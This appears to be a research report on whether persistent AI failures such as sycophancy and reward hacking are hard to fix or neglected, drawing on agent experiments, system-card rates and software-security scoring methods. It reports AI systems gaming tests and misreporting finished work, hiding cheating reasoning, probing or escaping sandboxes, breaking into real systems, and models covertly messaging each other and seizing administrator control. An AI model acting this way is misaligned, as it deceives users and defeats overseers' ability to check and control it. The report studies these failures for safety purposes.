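The effort needed to fix a failure can vary a lot between models. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, built an agent that starts from a single example of bad behaviour, generates similar conversations, and adjusts the training settings over repeated attempts. The agent reduced sycophancy in Qwen-2.5-7B from 68% to 42% on the test by Sharma and colleagues, with no measurable loss on two tests of general ability. On Llama-3.1-8B, a model of about the same size, it reduced sycophancy by little more than 2 percentage points on its own test. Llama lost its other abilities so easily that the agent used 85% of its training data to preserve them.

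Zhang and colleagues also trained the Qwen model on a public dataset designed to reduce sycophancy, and the model became more sycophantic. Most of Chen and colleagues' agents adapted a technique from the paper that introduced this dataset, with some success. One failed attempt at a method is therefore weak evidence that the method doesn't work, and even weaker evidence that the AI failure it targets is hard to fix.

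In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied how to train a strong model when only a weaker model can label the examples. This is an open research problem rather than a failure class, but progress on it has a clear score. The score is the share closed of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and closed 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents then closed 97% in five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000. However, a fix for a small model may do nothing for a commercial one.

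According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also recovered 94% in mathematics and 47% in programming, neither of which the agents had worked on. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, the gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect their trial was too simple, because it tested one idea with one crude way of reading the model's preferences. Even so, the original $18,000 is not the cost of solving the problem in a commercial model.

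Chen and colleagues' own trial on a commercial model went better. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours and some 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 found a set of 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap in Petri audits. The released Opus 4.8, after the full training, had closed 72%. The comparison favours Sonnet 5 because it was optimising for these audits, while Anthropic's training has to cover many other kinds of behaviour. Still, the result suggests that most of the improvement on these ten failures takes little effort, even in a large model. The 28% of the gap that remained after Anthropic's far larger effort may be harder to close, though some of it could be noise or disagreement in the judge's scoring.

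### Does a cheap fix mean that nobody tried?

If five agents can mostly fix a failure in two days, the model's developer may have neglected it. The case for neglect is fairly strong for prompt injection in the small Qwen model, where the fix worked on the benchmarks, on the held-out test, in the audits and on a model twice the size. A developer with many times the resources could presumably have found something similar. The case is weaker for deception, where much of the behaviour remained in the audits, and weaker still for sycophancy.

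The choice of models makes neglect look more common than it is. For each failure, Chen and colleagues compared several small models and worked on the one with the most room to improve. This is sensible for testing a method, but it selects the model whose developer had done the least about that failure, or had done it least well. A fix that takes little effort in that model could take much more in one whose developer has already made the easy improvements.

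A developer may also have known of a fix and rejected it. All ten winning methods made the model worse at following precise instructions, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of the failures. None of these drops failed the capability check, which could not detect losses smaller than about 11 to 13 points. But if the methods had no real effect on this ability, and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, the chance that all ten would fall is about 1 in 1,000, though the results are not fully independent because several teams worked on the same model. The method that closed 96% of the gap on reward hacking also lowered the model's score in school mathematics by 10 points. The fixes that the agents found with little effort were often partial and had side effects, and few companies would release a model with losses like these.

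The ten failures were also probably easier to fix than most, because they all had benchmarks that give a score within minutes. Agents can make quick progress only with scores that fast, and measurement is often a large part of the work. The reward hacking in this study was also simple, such as choosing the answer that an announced score favours, and differs a good deal from the cheating that frontier models do on long programming tasks.

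The same approach could give a false impression of success when a failure is hard to measure. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that agents under pressure to produce good results will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice. Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. A log of such research could then record little effort for a fix that doesn't work.

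Chen and colleagues also did not test whether their fixes last. The agents trained finished models for half an hour, whereas a commercial developer may follow any safety training with a long period of reinforcement learning on programming and other tasks. If that training rewards the old behaviour again, the failure could return, and the developer would have to repeat the fix or change the rewards. A simple experiment could test this by applying one of the fixes, continuing with ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeating the audits at intervals. Any extra effort needed to keep the failure from returning would then count as part of the difficulty of fixing it.

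## What follows when a failure persists although its developer has strong reasons to fix it? The case of reward hacking

AI agents reduced simple reward hacking in a small model within hours, but the companies that sell large models still struggle with it. These companies rarely publish how much work they have put into the problem, so an outsider can try to infer it from their motives. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug is worth less to its users. Reward hacking also wastes training, because a model rewarded for cheating learns to cheat rather than to program. A company with such strong reasons to fix a problem has presumably worked hard on it, so if the problem persists, it is probably hard to fix.

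### From motive to effort

An April 2026 essay from Redwood Research applies this reasoning to Claude Mythos Preview's cheating on impossible tasks. The author also expects commercial pressure to fix the easily noticed and measured versions of the problem fairly quickly, but doubts that it will fix the rest.

In *anthropic has some alignment problems*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes as thezvi, argues that having strong reasons to fix a failure does not mean a developer will put in enough effort. He thinks even Anthropic gives safety less priority than its business interests over the next 3 to 12 months would justify. He has "zero doubt" that OpenAI and Anthropic greatly underinvested in repairing the flawed training environments in which models learn to cheat. In his view, a company finds it hard to slow down alone, even when slowing down is in its interest. He gives no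 figures for staff or money, so his assessment is only an informed opinion.

The disagreement changes the estimate of difficulty only modestly. In the earlier example, where a developer was equally likely to have spent 100 or 10,000 researcher-years on a persistent failure, the chance of intractability was 38%. Someone who trusts incentives might put 80% on the larger effort, which would raise the chance of intractability to 47%. Seeing the failure persist would also lower that person's probability of the larger effort from 80% to 68%.

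### Tasks that are easy to check and tasks that aren't

An author at Redwood mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long and difficult projects, often with agents that ran unsupervised for a long time. The models often skipped the harder parts of a task and reported that they had finished. They played down problems in their work, and on very hard tasks they quite often cheated without clearly saying so.

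In one case, the author asked Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program so that it could handle several operations at once and stop partway through. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed trivially. It described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When the author asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

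The essay attributes this behaviour mainly to how developers grade work during reinforcement learning. When a task can be checked automatically, such as writing a program that must produce a certain output, the grader can usually tell success from failure. A grader of a research report or a strategy mainly sees how good the work looks, so training rewards work that looks good. The author calls the result "apparent-success-seeking".

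Incentives should work best on tasks that are easy to check. Customers notice when a program crashes, and the developer can measure how often it crashes. If the task is a conceptual argument about which experts disagree, customers may not notice poor work, and the developer would struggle to train against it even if customers complained. Weak incentives and difficulty occur together on these tasks, so a failure that persists could be due to either.

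Though alarmed by the behaviour described in the essay, the author sees about a 70% chance that within a year it will be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using AI, and about a 45% chance that it will be almost completely gone. These forecasts apply to tasks that are as challenging for future models as the author's tasks were for current ones, and about as hard to check. The author thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks that are very hard to check.

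The essay also describes its author's attempts to reduce the problem as a user. The author gave the models checklists, had other models review their work, and stopped them from exiting until they stated that they had finished, which they sometimes did falsely. Measures tailored to the problem resolved about 80% of one part of it and 50% of another, but made the work slower and more bloated. Someone with no access to the training process could therefore reduce the problem considerably.

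### Rates in system cards

Anthropic regularly tests its models on coding tasks that have no honest solution, so the model should report that it can't do the task. Anthropic runs the test with and without an explicit instruction not to hack. The figures come from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, and from All Things How's article on Opus 4.7.

| Model | Hacking rate with no extra instruction | Hacking rate with an instruction not to hack |
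|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Redwood's author described Mythos Preview's 20% as similar to the rates of earlier models, but Anthropic's system card reports that the model hacked less than all its predecessors in both conditions. The difference from Opus 4.6 may be partly chance. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 attempts per model. With that many attempts, a drop from 37.5% to 20% would fall just short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.08), but the drop to 12.5% would be significant (p ≈ 0.01).

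The rate without an instruction was the same for Opus 4.7 as for Opus 4.6. Anthropic seems to have made its models much better at obeying a request not to cheat, without making Opus 4.7 any less inclined to cheat when there is no such request. The failure therefore appears to have resisted serious work if an observer looks only at the left column, and to have shrunk by two-thirds if they look only at the right.

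Instructions seem to have been less effective in 2025. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reproduces results from METR, which tests AI models. On one task, a model hacked in 80% of attempts with the original prompt and also in 80% when METR asked it not to cheat. The rate was 95% when METR asked it to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended. METR's model and task differed from Anthropic's, so the two sets of results don't measure a trend.

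Other results in system cards improved more clearly. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Mythos Preview hacked in 13.3% of cases, compared with 24.0% for Opus 4.6. When the models were told not to hack, the rates were 3.8% for Mythos Preview and 31.6% for Opus 4.6. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that read the system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that the model summarised its coding work dishonestly in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two models belong to different product lines, which may explain some of the gap. But overselling was one of Redwood's main complaints, and Anthropic published this result only two months after the essay.

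The essay's author would be cautious about such figures. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 called the model "a broadly well-aligned model", which did not match the author's experience. The essay suggests that Anthropic had fitted its training too closely to its own measures, but acknowledges that the author's use was unusual.

Anthropic has disclosed enough work on reward hacking to rule out complete neglect. According to its post on its alignment and security efforts, it has been building tools to detect reward hacking in training since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose reward hacking it noticed only late. During the month in spring 2026 when it froze its training environments, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems including reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated the flagged ones only after fixing them. Unlike the detection tools, these repairs count as effort to fix the failure.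 But Anthropic still had this many faulty environments a year or more after it began looking for them, which suggests that its earlier effort was too small.

### Rates outside developers' own tests

Rogero's report collects results from several outside groups. METR found that Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts at tasks from an early version of a programming benchmark. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a model review 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 on another benchmark, and the model classified 63% of the successful ones as having retrieved a known solution. The research organisation Transluce studied records of real coding sessions and found flagrant or highly consequential cheating in nearly 2% of them.

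Transluce's figure is the closest to what customers experience. Looking up a known answer invalidates a benchmark result but might not bother someone who just wants working code. Commercial pressure to fix reward hacking may therefore be weaker than the benchmark rates suggest, although a company also needs accurate benchmarks to guide its own research.

It is also unclear what would happen to reward hacking if nobody worked on it. Cursor found that more capable models generally hack more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench found the same pattern, except among Claude models, while SpecBench found that more capable models hack less. If hacking naturally increases with capability, a flat rate could hide successful work, as it could for sycophancy, but if hacking naturally decreases, a flat rate would be worse news.

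A flat rate can also hide progress when the tests get harder. Suppose a model cheats on 5% of one-hour tasks and 40% of eight-hour tasks, and its successor cheats on 5% of eight-hour tasks and 40% of week-long ones. A tester who always chooses tasks near the limit of the model's ability would measure 40% both times, even though the rate on eight-hour tasks had fallen from 40% to 5%. This is a realistic possibility, since a study by Kunvar Thaman, cited by Rogero, found that models that don't hack on standard tasks may start again on harder versions.

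Redwood's author uses the same fact to make the opposite criticism, that a fixed set of tasks makes new models look better behaved than they are in demanding use. A fixed set is better for judging whether developers' work has had any effect, though tasks near the limit of models' abilities give a better idea of what demanding users will experience. Harder tests can't easily explain the flat left column in the table, because no model can solve its impossible tasks honestly, but a more capable model may find more ways to cheat.

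Rogero concludes that the field has no remedy that will hold up as models become more capable. Making tests harder to exploit helps, but when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, its agents tried to get around the block with other commands. Penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the reasoning and cheat anyway. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed, so that it doesn't also learn to disobey. This has worked better but has known gaps, and the researchers who tested it recommend combining it with other defences. These partial successes are better evidence that reward hacking is hard to fix than developers' incentives are, because people tried the remedies.

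### A failure that shrank while nobody was tracking it

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The test prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that the real internet was a simulation, despite strong evidence against this, and published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*, meaning interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action.

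Biased reasoning and reward hacking are distinct but related. A model trying to pass a test may reason that a forbidden shortcut is technically within the rules. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some of its models try to escape their sandboxes (isolated computing environments) more often than others.

To find out whether biased reasoning was new, Anthropic ran 12 simulated scenarios five times each on models going back to Claude 4. A grader scored the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Most of the older models averaged between 4.5 and 5.9, and Mythos 5 averaged about 4. The newer Opus 5 averaged about 1.7, and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. Anthropic had not closely tracked this behaviour before the incidents, so the improvement was a side effect of other changes in training. Someone who counted only work aimed at biased reasoning would have found almost none, and might have concluded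 that the problem was trivial.

Anthropic hypothesizes that better training environments caused the improvement. These include alignment environments that teach a model to respect boundaries, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only if it accepts failure. To test the hypothesis, Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning, with an average score of about 5.2. Further training with more alignment environments lowered the score to about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. The test compared only two training runs, and Anthropic did not find a single root cause. It is still much better evidence than a trend across models, because both runs started from the same point.

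Whether behaviour improved overall depends on the test. Anthropic also simulated a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and some programming tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking its sandbox.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
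| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on both tests, but no better than Opus 4.6 on the first. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact rates, because the model running the exercise tried to provoke bad behaviour. The models took severely harmful actions only when they believed, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake.

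### When speed and usability come first

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with an early set of these alignment environments and one without them but with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. The second did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the environments made the model lazier. Anthropic released the second version and is now reasonably confident that removing the environments was a mistake.

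In this case, the commercial incentive worked against the fix. Customers want a model that doesn't cheat, but they also want one that keeps going and doesn't ask too many questions, which is much easier to notice in a short trial. The incentives argument covers only the harm from the failure, but developers also weigh the drawbacks of the fix, as they do when reducing sycophancy could make a model less warm.

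A developer with strong reasons to prevent a failure may still choose a quick repair over a long pause in training, as OpenAI did in 2026. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for over two months, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. It removed the models' access and fixed the weaknesses they had used, but continued the training. Within days, the models had found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

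Suppliers may also be part of the problem. Mowshowitz quotes an industry source who had heard that Anthropic stopped buying some training environments from outside vendors because the products were so faulty. This is second-hand, but if it is true, some of the work of preventing reward hacking falls to companies that don't suffer all of its consequences.

Mowshowitz doesn't think more effort of this kind would be enough. He expects that a developer could reduce the share of exploitable environments from 10% to perhaps 1%, but never to zero, and that more capable models will have other problems anyway. A reader replied that the share needn't reach zero, because a model will stop trying to cheat if it usually gets caught and can't tell which environments are unguarded. Mowshowitz's view implies that the failure is partly neglected and partly intractable, while the reader's implies that better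 detection and enforcement could largely solve it.

### Improving only what the tests measure

A developer can work hard on a failure and improve only its own measurements of it. In an experiment that Mowshowitz discusses, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 exploitable environments. The model became willing to attack simulated outside systems to get a high score, and it hacked 97% of the time on impossible tasks. Yet its overall score in Anthropic's automated alignment audit improved slightly, from 4.34 to 4.20, where lower is better. A company that relied on that score alone would have seen no reason to do more.

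Anthropic's pre-release tests had a similar gap. They gave no warning of the incidents because they had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real. Training can also defeat a measure directly. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a reward meant to encourage honesty, and the model learned to collect it by adding excessive disclaimers. This was one of the reasons Anthropic discarded three days of training.

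### Evidence that would separate the explanations

These explanations for the persistence of reward hacking imply different results, at least in part.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| It is hard to fix. | Much more work on the same model brings little improvement, at several companies. |
| Developers put speed or usability first. | Known remedies lower the rate a lot when someone applies them, and internal records show that developers postponed or dropped them. |
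| Tests keep getting harder. | The rate falls on a fixed set of old tasks but stays level on tasks near the limit of each new model. |
| Developers improve only what they measure. | The rate falls on their own tests but not on outsiders' tests that they haven't seen. |

Anthropic's experiment with alignment environments is the best existing example of the second kind of evidence, but it measured biased reasoning rather than reward hacking. Repeating the comparison for reward hacking, with several amounts of alignment training, would show how quickly the returns diminish. Outside testers could check the third explanation with fairly little effort by running old and new models on both old and new tasks. To check the fourth, they would have to keep some tests secret, including long projects that take an expert hours to judge.

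Redwood's forecasts can be checked in April 2027. If the behaviour has by then gone from tasks that are easy to check but remains on those that are hard to check, as the author expects, either neglect or difficulty could still explain what is left. To tell them apart, a developer would have to pay experts to grade work on the hard-to-check tasks carefully, train a model on their judgements, and see whether the model stopped overselling. The author thinks something like this will eventually be necessary. A serious attempt that failed would be much stronger evidence of difficulty than the persistence of reward hacking so far.

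## How would one estimate the effort spent on a single failure class?

An outsider estimating how hard developers have tried to fix a particular failure has to combine papers, staff numbers and disclosures, and fill the gaps with assumptions. The procedure below is original to this report and untested. Its main use is to make each assumption explicit, so that someone with better information can replace it.

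### The procedure

1. Fix the failure and the period. Write down which behaviours count, such as giving way on facts or taking the user's side in a quarrel, and choose a start date and an end date.
2. List the suspected causes, with the evidence for each.
3. Collect the papers, staff, dedicated training objectives, release evaluations and disclosed mitigations. For each, note which cause it could have removed, and set aside work that only measures the failure.
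4. Convert what remains into researcher-years, with a low and a high value. For a team, multiply the number of people by the share of their time and by the number of years. For a paper, assume an amount of work per paper.
5. Remove double counting. A company's paper and its authors' salaried time are the same work, so they can't both go into the total.
6. Adjust for unpublished work by multiplying the figure from papers by a low and a high factor. A figure from staff time already includes this work.
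7. Update the judgement of difficulty by applying the formula for failed effort to the low total and to the high one.

Multiplying all the low values together, and then all the high ones, gives a wider range than most estimators would believe, because some of the errors should cancel. But it is a reasonable way to test whether a conclusion holds even if every guess is wrong in the same direction.

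### Sycophancy up to March 2025

March 2025 is a convenient end date for estimating the effort spent on sycophancy, because the paper count by Strauss and colleagues stops there and the flattering GPT-4o update came a month later. The total therefore excludes the work OpenAI did in response to the scandal.

The suspected causes include human raters who prefer agreement, reward signals that magnify this preference, and perhaps growing model capability. Nobody has sorted the papers by cause, so we have to use a single total here, which probably overstates the effort spent on whichever cause matters most.

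The evidence other than papers is thin, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said how much staff time it spent on sycophancy. That leaves the 22 papers in the "behavioral" group, after adjustment for authorship. If each took between one and three researcher-years, and unpublished work multiplied the total by between 1 and 10, the calculation is

22 papers × 1 to 3 researcher-years = 22 to 66 researcher-years

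22 to 66 researcher-years × 1 to 10 = 22 to 660 researcher-years

This report assumes, for illustration, a 20% prior probability that a failure is intractable, and thresholds between 1 and 100,000 researcher-years for tractable failures. Under these assumptions, sycophancy's persistence raises the probability that it is intractable to between 25% and 36%. Even at the high estimate, its persistence is only modest evidence that sycophancy is hard to fix.

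The work per paper and the factor for unpublished work are both guesses, though there is some evidence that the factor is above 1. OpenAI reported releasing five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within about a year, each with new post-training. Some of this work may have affected sycophancy, but we can't infer from the number of updates how many people worked on it.

The 22 papers are also the wrong set to count, and some of the resulting errors raise the estimate while others lower it. The group includes papers on persuasion, addictive features and reward hacking, and many of its sycophancy papers probably test no remedy, so a strict count would be smaller.

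But the count also leaves out papers with no author at its eleven institutions, and it includes only those institutions' share of the authorship of each remaining paper. Strauss and colleagues report that this adjustment for authorship shrinks their whole sample by about two-fifths. If the same holds for the behavioral group, counting each paper in full would raise the 22 to about 37.

The following table shows how the result changes when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

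| Assumption changed | Effort (researcher-years) | Probability of intractability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22–660 | 25–36% |
| A quarter of the papers are about sycophancy | 5.5–165 | 23–31% |
| Outside co-authors get full credit | 37–1,100 | 27–39% |
| There is no unpublished work | 22–66 | 25–28% |
| The most effort people could realistically spend is 10,000 researcher-years | 22–660 | 27–46% |
| The most effort people could realistically spend is 1,000 researcher-years | 22–660 | 31–81% |
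| The prior is 5% | 22–660 | 7–11% |
| The prior is 50% | 22–660 | 58–70% |

Among the inputs that measure effort, unpublished work matters most, because it varies by a factor of ten, while the work per paper varies by only a factor of three. But the prior and the upper limit on realistic effort matter more than either, and counting papers or staff can't supply them. For example, someone who thinks society would never spend more than 1,000 researcher-years on sycophancy should treat 660 researcher-years without a fix as a serious sign that the problem is intractable.

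With the original upper limit of 100,000, it would take about 5,600 researcher-years of failed work to make intractability as likely as not. That is more than the roughly 3,000 researcher-years implied by McAleese's figures for the whole history of technical AI safety. On these assumptions, sycophancy's persistence is weak evidence of difficulty even if the paper count is wrong.

Staff numbers provide a rough check on the estimate from papers. Arb Research counted about 500 people in "iterative alignment". If they had spent between 1% and 20% of their time on sycophancy from the start of 2023 to March 2025, the total would be 11 to 225 researcher-years, which mostly overlaps with the estimate from papers. The overlap only weakly supports that estimate, because the shares of time are guesses too and the teams were probably smaller in 2023.

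OpenAI's quick progress after the scandal also fits a judgement that sycophancy was probably tractable, though one case can't validate the procedure.

### Scoring the fixes instead of the effort

If a developer could have applied a cheap and well-known fix and didn't, we can call the failure neglected without knowing how many people worked on it. Software security has a method of this kind. The term "unforgivable vulnerability" comes from Christey (2007), in *Unforgivable Vulnerabilities*, who proposed five criteria for a flaw that should never have reached customers:

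- many other developers have made the same mistake before
- books and articles explain the problem
- the flaw is obvious to anyone who considers possible attacks
- the simplest form of the attack works
- a tester could find it within five minutes

A flaw is unforgivable if it meets the first two criteria and at least two of the other three. Christey treats a flaw that meets all five as a strong sign that the developer lacked security awareness and adequate testing.

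In January 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) turned the idea into a method that scores how hard fixes are to implement. *A method to assess 'forgivable' vs 'unforgivable' vulnerabilities* rates each of 11 general mitigations from 1 (easy or cheap) to 3 (hard or expensive) on cost, on how widely developers know and understand it, and on technical feasibility. A mitigation counts as easy if its ratings total 3 or 4, medium if they total 5 or 6, and hard if they total 7 to 9. These are five of the scores.

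| Mitigation | Cost | Knowledge | Feasibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that input has the expected form | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 (easy) |
| Converting input to a safe type, such as a number | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 (medium) |
| Using vetted libraries or frameworks | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 (medium) |
| Designing the product securely from the start | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 (hard) |
| Choosing a safer programming language | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 (hard) |

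An analyst judges a flaw by working out which mitigations would have prevented it and looking up their scores. In NCSC's worked example, an attacker could insert commands into a database query. The vendor fixed the flaw with three changes, two of medium difficulty and one easy. NCSC classes the flaw as unforgivable because one of those changes was easy.

That rule is sound if any one of the changes would have been enough. If the vendor needed all three, the hardest would better indicate how hard the whole repair was. The scores also assume that developers build in a mitigation from the start, and NCSC warns that cost and feasibility scores rise dramatically when developers add it later.

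The knowledge score makes it harder to separate neglect from difficulty. Converting input to a safe type is as cheap and feasible as a mitigation can be, and it is rated medium only because few developers know about it. Not knowing about a fix may excuse an individual developer, but widespread ignorance of it is a sign that the field has neglected the problem. An AI version should therefore report the three scores separately.

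### Software weaknesses that never leave the list

NCSC's scores can also be used to test whether a weakness's persistence shows that it is hard to fix. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, regularly lists the 25 most dangerous types of software weakness. Its *Stubborn Weaknesses in the CWE Top 25* (2023) identifies 15 types that appeared on all five lists from 2019 to 2023, and infers from this that they are "the most challenging weaknesses that exist today".

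NCSC matched each type of weakness on the 2023 list to its mitigations. Of the 15 stubborn types, ten have at least one mitigation that NCSC scores as easy. For two of these ten, the only mitigation listed is checking the input, which has the lowest possible score for difficulty. Only two of the 15 have just hard mitigations. Most of the stubborn types therefore seem to persist for reasons other than the lack of an easy mitigation.

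The comparison has limits. A mitigation that is easy to apply in one program may be hard to get into millions of programs written by developers with different training. An easy mitigation may also prevent only some instances of a weakness. And because the list always has 25 entries, a type of weakness can stay on it while becoming less common. Even so, a fault can remain near the top of a well-publicised list for five years although an easy mitigation exists, and the same could be true of an AI failure.

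### What an AI version would require

The sycophancy in GPT-4o's April 2025 update comes close to unforgivable by Christey's criteria. Researchers had found sycophancy in models from several companies and published tests for it, and asking a model "Are you sure?" after a correct answer takes less than five minutes. The case also looks strong by NCSC's rule. OpenAI used an instruction in the system prompt to reduce much of the harm within days. One might score that fix 1 for cost and 1 for knowledge, since it is cheap and well known, and 2 for feasibility, since such instructions can make a model colder. The total of 4 counts as easy.

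This verdict concerns only the developer's conduct in one release. Removing sycophancy altogether could still be hard, because a prompt may fix crude flattery without fixing one-sided advice.

Scoring AI failures consistently would require a shared catalogue of failure classes and their causes. MITRE's catalogue has more than 900 entries, but changes in method still affect its lists. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) explains that the newest list no longer adds the counts of narrower categories to broader ones. One of the 15 stubborn types, a broad category of memory errors, dropped off the list, probably for that reason. An AI failure class could likewise seem to disappear because researchers had renamed or divided it.

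Each mitigation would also need test results from several models, since a fix for sycophancy that works on one may do little for another. NCSC has no separate score for side effects, which seem to be the main obstacle for sycophancy. The scores would need dates as well, because a developer should be held only to fixes that were public before it released its model. Christey notes that one type of flaw was well known in 2007 but rare in 2001, so the same mistake would have been forgivable six years earlier.

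### Records that would narrow the range

Companies' internal records would improve the estimate for sycophancy. Records of staff time per failure would replace both guesses in the calculation. If unpublished work had tripled the total, for example, the range would shrink from 22–660 researcher-years to 66–198, and the probability of intractability would be 28–32%. Records of training runs would show how many remedies a company had tried and how much each one lowered the rate of sycophancy.

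Rejected fixes would probably be the most informative. If a company had found a change that removed most sycophancy but declined it because users found the model cold, we would know that the failure was tractable if the company accepted a colder model, however many researcher-years had gone into it. A list of remedies that didn't work would be direct evidence that the failure is hard to fix.

The most promising route to such records in late 2026 is to place outside evaluators inside the companies. In October, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company says some information about computing power and training is too commercially sensitive to publish, and that it is giving evaluators deep access instead. METR will publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR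 Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, so a figure for staff or computing power might not be published.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. METR will examine misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will help monitor and debug training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers.

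The other two assessors' work is more useful for estimating effort. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's alignment evaluations after post-training, to see how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. The review could show how seriously OpenAI measures reward hacking, but not how much the company has done to reduce it.

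Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' control. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI has promised this team access to "training intervention records". If those records include interventions that failed or OpenAI dropped, they are the closest thing to a log of attempted fixes that any outsider is due to see. However, the records concern subversion, and none of the four assessments is about sycophancy.

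The terms also limit what Apollo Research can publish. It may report what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish the finding independently. It may also say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. The restriction matters for rejected fixes because the reasons for dropping one may exist mainly in the memories of the people involved.

Critics consider the access too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz welcomes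 the programme but argues it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

An audit required by state law could go further, because the company wouldn't negotiate the audit's scope with the auditor. But an auditor checks a company against a rule or the company's own written policy, so a company could pass without disclosing how many people worked on a failure, unless the law or the policy required it to keep that record.

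Safety cases are another possible source of information about effort. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI describes the first embedded assessments as a complement to its own safety cases for training runs. A safety case would naturally describe the measures that worked, since its purpose is to justify continuing. To help estimate difficulty, it would also have to list the measures the developer tried and abandoned, with the staff time and computing power spent on each.
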